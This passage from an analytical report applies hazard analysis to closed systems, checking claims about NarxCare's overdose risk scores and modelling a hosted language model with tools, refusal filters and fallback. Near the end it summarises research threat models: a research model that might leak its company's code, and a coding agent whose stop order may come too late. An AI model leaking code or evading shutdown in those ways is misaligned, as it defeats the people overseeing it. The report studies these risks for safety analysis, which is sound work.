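The 2022 team listed diagnoses, arrest history and method of payment among the data about the patient, and from these derived losses such as higher scores for poor people and for survivors of sexual assault. But according to the 2021 manual, the Overdose Risk Score then used only data from the prescription database, although the company was trying to add criminal justice and insurance data. A spokesperson told WIRED that the developers had built the score to accept other sources but "no states have chosen to do so". Bamboo Health now states that no part of NarxCare has ever contained criminal history or medical claims, and that its analytics leave out the method of payment.

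All these statements come from the vendor, but they agree with each other and with the published list of inputs. The weights on that list total between 92.5 and 95.5 percent, depending on the three that Bamboo Health gives only as "<1%". The rest probably belongs to age, since the manual gives that weight as a range, and an outsider could ask Bamboo Health to confirm this.

WIRED's reporting supports one of the more unusual entries on the 2022 list, prescriptions for pets. It describes Kathryn, a woman in Michigan with endometriosis and two sick dogs. Veterinarians had prescribed the dogs opioids, benzodiazepines and barbiturates, and such prescriptions are recorded under the owner's name. In July 2020 a hospital stopped her opioids after a staff member mentioned the high scores in her chart. About two weeks later, her gynecologist dropped her as a patient, citing "a report from the NarxCare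 database". Kathryn herself attributes the scores to the dogs' prescriptions. The company told WIRED that pets very rarely raise a score, but did not deny that they can.

The documents also confirm that a patient can get a misleadingly high score. In an example in the 2023 manual, a woman who has taken only benzodiazepines has a narcotic score of 30, although no pharmacy has ever given her a narcotic. Bamboo Health designed the score this way to make doctors think about the danger of combining the drugs. A doctor who hasn't read the example could conclude that she has taken opioids.

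The team's count of 27 jurisdictions with a machine-learned score is harder to judge. Bamboo Health reports that more than 20 states use NarxCare, which is consistent with the count, especially since the team included scores from any vendor. But a state that uses NarxCare may show only Narx Scores, which are not machine-learned. According to WIRED, at least eight states had signed up for the Overdose Risk Score in 2021. The footnote with the count does not name the states, so nobody can check each one.

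Such a count also goes out of date quickly. Hill (2021), in *Texas Prescription Monitoring Program and Pharmacy Law Updates*, reports that Texas stopped paying for NarxCare on August 31, 2021, leaving organizations to buy it themselves. Two years later, the Texas Board of Nursing (2023) announced that NarxCare would bring "machine learning risk scores" to the state's database. The team cited a 2021 Texas manual, which by 2022 may have described a product that many users in the state no longer had. Evidence for a single state can be much firmer. For example, Kiefer (2026), in *PDMP in Practice*, lists overdose risk scores for all patients among the features of Alabama's program.

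| Finding in the 2022 study | Result of the check | Could the team have known? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's objective is to minimize diversion | Wrong for both kinds of score | Yes, from the 2021 manual |
| The system could increase overdose deaths | Possible, but unproven | No |
| Arrests, diagnoses and payment method affect the score | No good evidence that they do | Mostly, from the 2021 manual and WIRED |
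| Pets' prescriptions affect the score | Supported, though the vendor calls it very rare | Yes, from WIRED |
| A score can default to zero | Confirmed where data are missing | Unclear |
| A patient can get too high a score | Confirmed by the vendor's own example | Only in general |
| 27 of 51 jurisdictions use a machine-learned score | Plausible for scores in general, doubtful for machine-learned ones | In part, by asking each state |

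The team in the first row got the model wrong even though it had a public manual with the answer in it, so inside access wouldn't have helped. The remedy was to label each claim about the model as stated, inferred or assumed, as in the Idaho example.

### Refusals that do not depend on the model

The 2023 paper warns that the system may make doctors so cautious that they deny patients the best treatment "to protect their own ratings". This warning has held up better than any of the paper's claims about the model. Sarah Wakeman, a doctor at Massachusetts General Hospital who uses NarxCare, told WIRED that prescribers "have gotten really scared". The magazine also cites research in which about 43 percent of US clinics refused new patients who needed opioids, though that figure includes refusals for reasons unrelated to scores. The 2026 ethnography found the same fear among doctors.

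The team's assumption that the system tracks the average score of each doctor's patients remains unconfirmed. The score chapters in the vendor's manuals describe scores only for patients. The finding doesn't depend on this assumption, because a doctor who thinks investigators look at high-scoring patients has the same reason to avoid those patients.

This finding doesn't depend on any facts about the model either. Even if the Overdose Risk Score were perfect, a frightened doctor would still turn away the patients with high scores, who would then be the people in most danger. If the score were random, the doctor would turn away patients at random. Turning patients away is unsafe in both cases, so nothing Bamboo Health could disclose about its model would remove that action from the analysis.

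### Sorting the findings

An analyst can test every entry by asking whether it would still hold with a perfect model and with a random one. An entry that holds in both cases holds for any model. If an entry depends on some property of the model, the analyst writes that property down as an assumption. If no public source can support or refute the assumption, the analyst needs internal facts to settle the entry.

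| Does it depend on the model? | Finding | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| No | A doctor refuses a high-scoring patient for fear of an investigation | Doctors see the scores and believe that authorities judge them by their patients |
| No | A pharmacist relies on a score that leaves out a drug dispensed the same day | Pharmacies report with a delay |
| On a stated assumption | Most patients with a high Overdose Risk Score will not die of an overdose | Deaths are rare, and the score is about as accurate as the vendor reports |
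| On a stated assumption | A pet's prescription raises its owner's score | The program does not remove veterinary prescriptions first |
| On a stated assumption | A doctor stops addiction treatment because it raised the score | The state uses the newer version |
| On internal facts | The score is less accurate for one group of patients | Results for each group |
| On internal facts | The developers left out an input that would have protected some patients | Records of what they considered and why |

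The 2022 study's nine entries on developers' decisions belong in the last group. So does the question of how much more risk a score in the 700s indicates than one below 200. According to the 2021 manual, the odds of an overdose death are 141 times as high. The 2023 manual gives 28 times for what it calls version 1 of the score, and the 2024 manual gives 630 times for the newer version. Those figures come from the data used to build the models. In the other state that Bamboo Health used to check the newer version, patients scoring 500 or more had 4.8 times the odds. Different versions and samples could explain the differences, but only the company has the records to show which figure a doctor should believe.

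Entries can move from one group to another. Ohio's guide says that the Overdose Risk Score takes account of certain patient demographics, which the older version did not use, so an analyst can infer that Ohio has the newer one. The addiction treatment scenario therefore needs one fewer assumption in that state. The guide also reveals another hazard. The score ignores past non-fatal overdoses, so someone revived in an emergency department last month could have a low score. Ohio began reporting such overdoses to its database in December 2024 and shows them separately from the score.

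A finding that holds whatever the model is may still depend on hidden facts about people, and it does not show how often the harm happens. An analyst can still use the test to decide which entries to publish first, since the vendor cannot answer findings that pass it by citing a trade secret.

### A blind trial in the nuclear industry

The prescription team had the benefit of hindsight. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body funded largely by power companies, ran a better test, which was blind. Analysts applied several methods to an emergency cooling system without knowing about a past incident involving it. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis*, a set of slides, describes the aim as seeing which methods could identify the accident. According to Leveson and Thomas, only STPA did.

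The system pumps water into a reactor in an emergency. A steam turbine drives the pump, and a controller regulates the turbine's speed by adjusting a governor valve. *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries* (Thomas, 2018) reports that no component failed in the incident. Charts in these slides mark two percentages, which appear to measure how far a steam valve has opened. One signal starts the system at 0 percent, and another enables the controller at 17 percent. If so, steam was reaching the turbine before the controller began to regulate its speed, and the turbine could speed up past the limit at which it shuts down.

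The STPA analysts recorded a case in which the controller opens the governor valve further during an accident although the turbine is already spinning too fast. One cause they listed was an enabling signal that arrives too late because the switch on the steam valve is misaligned or its setting is too high.

This is evidence that the method works, but not that it works without inside knowledge of the design. EPRI hid the incident from the analysts but let them see the design, so they knew about the switch and its setting, much as an insider would know a program's thresholds. Someone with only a general description of the cooling system could have written down the unsafe action, but would have had trouble finding its cause.

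The trial also seems to have been scored on hits, with no penalty for false alarms. Thomas lists more than a dozen possible causes for the one unsafe action, including a failed sensor and the wrong kind of fluid, and does not mark the late signal as the most likely. A method that listed every conceivable cause would pass such a test. The trial covered only one incident. In its reports on digital systems in nuclear plants, EPRI was more reserved than STPA's advocates. It concluded that no single method, in its current form, covered all the hazards, and suggested combining two existing ones.

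### When methods and analysts disagree

The methods disagree partly because engineers designed them to look for different things. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that most safety tools are 50 to 70 years old and assume a set of accident causes that is no longer complete. The cooling system fits this argument, since searching for broken parts is a poor way to find accidents in which nothing breaks. The argument also suggests that STPA adds least for simple equipment that mostly fails by wearing out.

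Two teams using the same method can disagree as well. In human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely operators are to make mistakes, US researchers had more than one team apply each of several methods. They compared the predictions with what crews did during accident scenarios in a nuclear plant's training simulator. This let them separate a method's faults from those of the people using it.

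The two STPA studies of machine learning can't do that, because only one team analyzed each system. Jatho and colleagues call the process repeatable but warn that its results depend on the experts involved, "much more so than a conventional safety analysis effort". They credit their sociologist with improving both analyses, so a team without one might have produced a different list from the same manuals.

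Having two teams analyze the same documents separately would be an easy way to estimate how many hazards both miss. Biologists use a similar method to estimate fish populations. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards and the other finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so it may have found half of all the hazards, which would put the total at 30. The two lists together contain 25, so both teams would have missed about five. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the obvious hazards.

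However, the teams could agree and still be wrong. Two teams that skipped the same chapter of the manual, for example, could both conclude that the score was about diversion.

### Drafts by language models

Language models make it very cheap to produce extra lists. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to draft much of an STPA for a small application that recommends hiking trails. They started with 20 groups of people and organizations that the application might affect, and arrived at 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Going through all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. The model then merged the hazards into 50, with human supervision.

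Some of the output was useful. Hong and colleagues would not have thought of the application sending hikers into ecologically sensitive areas, and a later step showed that their plan for a monitoring dashboard did not ensure that anyone would look at it. But another of the 50 hazards is that the system "lacks a centralized dashboard", which is a missing solution rather than a dangerous state. They designed safeguards for only three of the 50 hazards and left developers to judge what is relevant and important.

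The article is a position paper with one worked example. The example had no hidden incident for the model to find, so it shows that a language model can write hazards quickly but not that it finds the right ones. Today's models are much more capable than GPT-4o and would probably need less supervision, but they still couldn't read Bamboo Health's design records.

A language model's fluent draft is also risky when the system is closed, because the model may fill gaps with whatever people have written most often. According to WIRED, academics have published hundreds of pages about NarxCare, including discussions of arrest records and diagnoses that the vendor denies using. A language model could state as fact that NarxCare uses these inputs, then derive many plausible hazards from that claim.

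An analyst can reduce this risk by giving the model the manuals and requiring an exact quotation for every statement about the product. A person then checks each quotation against the page and marks any statement without a matching quotation as assumed. The same rule would have caught the claim about diversion, because Appriss mentions only overdose deaths in its account of how it built the score.

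## Closed language-model services

Unlike NarxCare, which is a finished product with a manual, a hosted language model is more like a component that other companies build into their products through an API. A provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI runs the model on its own servers. The code and training data for these models are usually as secret as Bamboo Health's, but different information about them is public.

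API documentation takes the place of the manual. For a major model, the provider usually also publishes a system card, which reports the tests it ran and the risks it found. The provider's safety framework sets out which dangers it looks for and how it will respond to them. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with the service, and an incident report explains a past failure. Outside testing is easier than with NarxCare, because anyone with an account can query a hosted model.

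### A refund, from request to payment

Developers can give a language model tools, such as one that looks up an order or issues a refund, and let it decide when to use them. Suppose a laboratory supply shop builds a customer service assistant on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and gives it a refund tool.

According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". It writes a structured request with the tool's name and the values to use, such as an order number. The shop's application reads the request, runs its own code and sends the result back. The proposed refund is issued when the application runs that code, so the shop can put a check just before that step. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same arrangement. It also advises developers not to make the model fill in an order number that the application already knows, which removes one way of refunding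 the wrong order.

Anthropic's servers run some other tools, including web search, usually before the application receives the response. The shop can leave web search off, but it can't inspect each search before it runs. If the model put a customer's name into a search, the shop would find out only after the name had left the conversation.

The fourth controller in the example is the provider's filters. These are classifiers, programs that check requests and answers for prohibited content. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a help page for users of its apps, explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results.

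| Controller | What it does | What it has to go on | What an outsider cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Asks for a refund | The assistant's replies | What the user intends |
| Model | Proposes a tool request | The conversation, the tool's description and earlier results, but never the tool's code | Why it chose that request |
| Application | Offers the tools and runs the requests | The request and the shop's own records | The shop's code and checks |
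| Provider's filters | Stop an answer | What the model reads and writes, and signals about how far to trust the account | Thresholds and error rates |

Two hazards are enough here, and their numbering restarts at H-1. In H-1, the shop pays money it does not owe. In H-2, a customer does not get urgent safety information.

| No. | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| UCA-1 | The application runs a refund request from a model that a filter has stopped, although a replacement model has made the same request [H-1] |
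| UCA-2 | The filter stops an answer while a customer needs first-aid advice about a chemical [H-2] |

UCA-1 could happen when a customer returns a faulty reagent and describes the failed experiment. The model requests a refund and starts writing about a replacement, but the filter mistakes the experiment for dangerous biology and stops the response. The shop has enabled an option called fallback, so a second model continues the answer. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that when a response arrives piece by piece, the second model receives only the first model's text, not its tool requests, so it may request the refund again. If it does, the response contains both requests, and an application that runs every request it finds, as the basic instructions for tools suggest, pays the customer twice.

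Anthropic tells developers to drop the first model's tool requests when they send the conversation back for the next turn, but by then a simple application has already paid the refund. Anthropic also tells them to discard partial output after a refusal, so a careful developer might avoid the mistake. The scenario assumes that the second model repeats the request, which the shop could test with a dummy refund tool. Whatever the test shows, the safety requirement is that the application must not pay a second refund for the same return.

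UCA-2 depends on how the API reports a refusal. A refusal returns the standard HTTP success code, and it contains no text if the filter acts before the model writes anything. An application that checks only for error codes would then show the customer a blank reply. NarxCare's three zeros for missing data cause a similar problem, but Anthropic's response has a separate field that marks it as a refusal. The shop only has to read that field and show an emergency number.

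In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to a calendar assistant that can list events, change them and send email. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease, and the assistant reveals the appointment to the user's colleagues while rescheduling a meeting. They propose that software outside the model check every tool request and block any email containing details its recipient should not see. An automated search of a formal model found leaks without these checks and none with them.

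The search covered a simplified assistant and sequences of limited length, and the check works only if someone has correctly labeled the private data. But the analysis required no knowledge of the language model's internals, because the rule applies to whatever the model proposes.

### What Anthropic's documentation leaves out

Anthropic lists the kinds of request its filters block, such as those that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but does not publish the thresholds or error rates. Its billing rules give some indication of the error rates, because Anthropic charges for a refusal that arrives before any output only in categories where it measures few false alarms, and cybersecurity is not one of them. A company that sells security software should therefore expect more mistaken refusals than the laboratory shop.

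If the shop uses the default setting, it also can't look up in advance which model will take over after a refusal, because Anthropic does not publish the routing for each model. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 5.5 hands biology requests to Opus 5, and the API may do the same. The API response includes the name of the model that answered, so the shop can keep a record.

Model changes are better documented. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each model ID refers to one fixed set of weights. An updated model gets a new ID, whereas Bamboo Health replaced the model behind its Overdose Risk Score and kept the name. Anthropic can still change the filters, the routing and the way the system picks words from the model's probabilities without changing the ID, and it acknowledges that these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behavior. An analyst can therefore record which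 model the shop used, but not which version of the filters.

Some changes in behavior surprise even the provider. In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that the first complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation. The company opened an investigation in late August and found three infrastructure bugs.

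A similar dispute followed in 2026 over Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Fortune (2026) reports that some users canceled their subscriptions and felt that Anthropic had dismissed their complaints before publishing an explanation. Incident reports like these are good evidence of causes that no outsider could have found, but they come after the harm, as the Therac-25 records did. An analyst should also read users' complaints, which in both disputes came before the incident reports.

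### What existing analyses used

In *From Silos to Systems*, Shalaleh Rismani, Roel Dobbe and AJung Moon introduced PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), which they developed by applying STPA to three systems. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) examined a language model that does research inside an AI company and might try to leak the company's code. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* analyzed a similar setting, a coding agent inside an unnamed developer.

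| Analysis | Information used | Example of a finding |
|---|---|---|
| PHASE: sepsis warning for premature babies | One meeting with the developers and a published paper | If a hospital requires doctors to follow the alert, the program becomes a controller |
| PHASE: automated insulin dosing | Monthly meetings with two researchers over eight months | The pump may fail to release enough insulin |
| PHASE: images for storyboards | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants | Developers may choose a filter threshold that lets harmful images through |
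| Mylius | A published sketch of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough | Security staff may lack the authority to shut the model down when managers want the research finished |
| *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches* | Safety frameworks, system cards, risk reports and laws | An order to stop the agent may come after it has done damage |

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon found that the steps of STPA work for AI with some adaptation. One adaptation allows a component to switch roles, as the sepsis alert does. The model in the refund assistant also switches roles, because it follows the user's instructions but decides when to ask for a payment. They also added a type of loss scenario in which an update or a new use gives the system abilities that its safeguards were not designed for. A provider's customers face this risk every time they move to a new model. None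 of the three systems was an agent that acts through tools, so PHASE plausibly fits the refund assistant, but this is untested.

Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that less structured methods may miss, because the analysis made explicit several causes that the safety case sketch had not. However, the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, and no second team looked for causes by another method. The study also started from a written scenario, so its control structure is complete by design and provides little evidence of how complete an analysis of a real service could be.

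Mylius also cites a pilot study at Google, in which two engineers used STPA part-time for five months to look for reliability problems. They found defects, and fixing these sooner would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The engineers worked inside the company, so the result supports STPA more than it supports the use of public sources.

The coding-agent study relied on the kinds of record that an outsider to a hosted model would use. It first combined the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with other public material into one description of a typical developer. It then checked whether each control loop in the description was complete, and found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The public record was fairly detailed about monitoring, access controls and code review, but much less so about who sets the rules. For four activities it named nobody responsible:

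- keeping the access rules up to date
- assessing catastrophic risks and summarizing the results every quarter
- pausing or restricting a model
- reporting incidents

It also named someone who could expand a model's use, but nobody who could restrict it. Companies may well have such people and not mention them. Still, these gaps are the study's most useful result, because an outsider can ask a developer about them.

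System cards and frameworks gave the study enough material for a plausible control structure, and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches* reports that the lack of information was less of a problem than expected. But a framework describes how work is supposed to be done, and a system card covers one model in tests that its developer chose. Neither could show how often reviewers approve the agent's code without reading it properly, so the study did not rank its hazards by likelihood or severity.

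### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the most recent comparison of developers, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The thirteen companies averaged 40.69, or about 36 without IBM, whose 95 was the highest score in the index's history. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each and disclosed nothing about their models' risks or how they reduce them.

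In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, companies that sell only to other businesses scored considerably higher than those that serve consumers, whether or not the latter also sell to businesses. The four business sellers averaged about five times as many points on the "upstream" part, which covers what goes into building a model. Business customers may ask harder questions before they buy, but with only four business sellers, one of them IBM, the pattern could be partly chance.

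The scores are at best a rough guide for a hazard analyst, since points for describing training data or energy use don't show who can shut a model down. The scores also go out of date. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* lists the scored models, including Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5. Newer models have since replaced all three. Anthropic did not submit a report on Claude 4, so the index team prepared one.

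### What the law makes public

Until recently, developers could choose what to publish. Three laws now limit that choice, mainly for companies with the most capable models.

| Law | Public documents | Documents for authorities only | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework; a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessment | Summaries of the risks from models used inside the company, normally every three months; reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days | January 1, 2026 |
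| New York's RAISE Act | A safety framework | Reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | A summary of the training data | Technical documentation on request; reports of serious incidents for models that pose systemic risks | August 2, 2025 for new models; August 2, 2027 for those already on the market |

The duties listed for SB 53 apply to large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers may remove trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why. SB 53 exempts the incident reports and internal-use summaries from California's public records law, so an outsider can't request them as one might request Idaho's NarxCare settings. Starting in 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services will publish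 a yearly report on incidents without identifying details.

The New York law is similar. It has the same revenue threshold and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026).

EU rules give outsiders limited information about closed models. Developers have to give technical information to companies that build on their models, but not to the public. Developers of the most capable models who sign a voluntary code of practice also send the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. They have to publish summaries of these documents only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

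These laws should make the published frameworks more consistent, and omitting a required element is now a legal problem as well as a gap in the analysis. But none of the duties in the table applies to the laboratory shop, which does not have to publish its list of tools or the checks it makes before paying a refund.

### Is the record as good as NarxCare's?

Anthropic documents the exchange between the model and the application better than any public source documents NarxCare. It specifies the fields of a refusal, explains who runs each tool, and describes a filter that enforces part of its usage policy, whereas nobody seems to enforce NarxCare's "sole justification" warning. An analyst with an account can also test some of Anthropic's statements directly.

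The public record is weaker on who controls the provider. In Idaho, an analyst can find the statute, the agency and the thresholds for unrequested reports. For an AI developer, the analyst may learn that someone can pause a model, but not who that person is or what information would reach them in time. The model is also harder to describe. A reader can recalculate a Narx Score by hand from the manual, but no public document lets a reader do the same for a language model's decision to request a refund.

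The largest gap in the public information is about applications. NarxCare shows much the same report wherever a state uses it, so one control structure can cover many clinics. But a hosted model is used in many products, each with its own tools, instructions and checks. The companies that make these products often publish little about those details, so the refund example uses an invented shop. An analyst would need a real shop's documentation as well as Anthropic's to model it in as much detail as the Idaho example.
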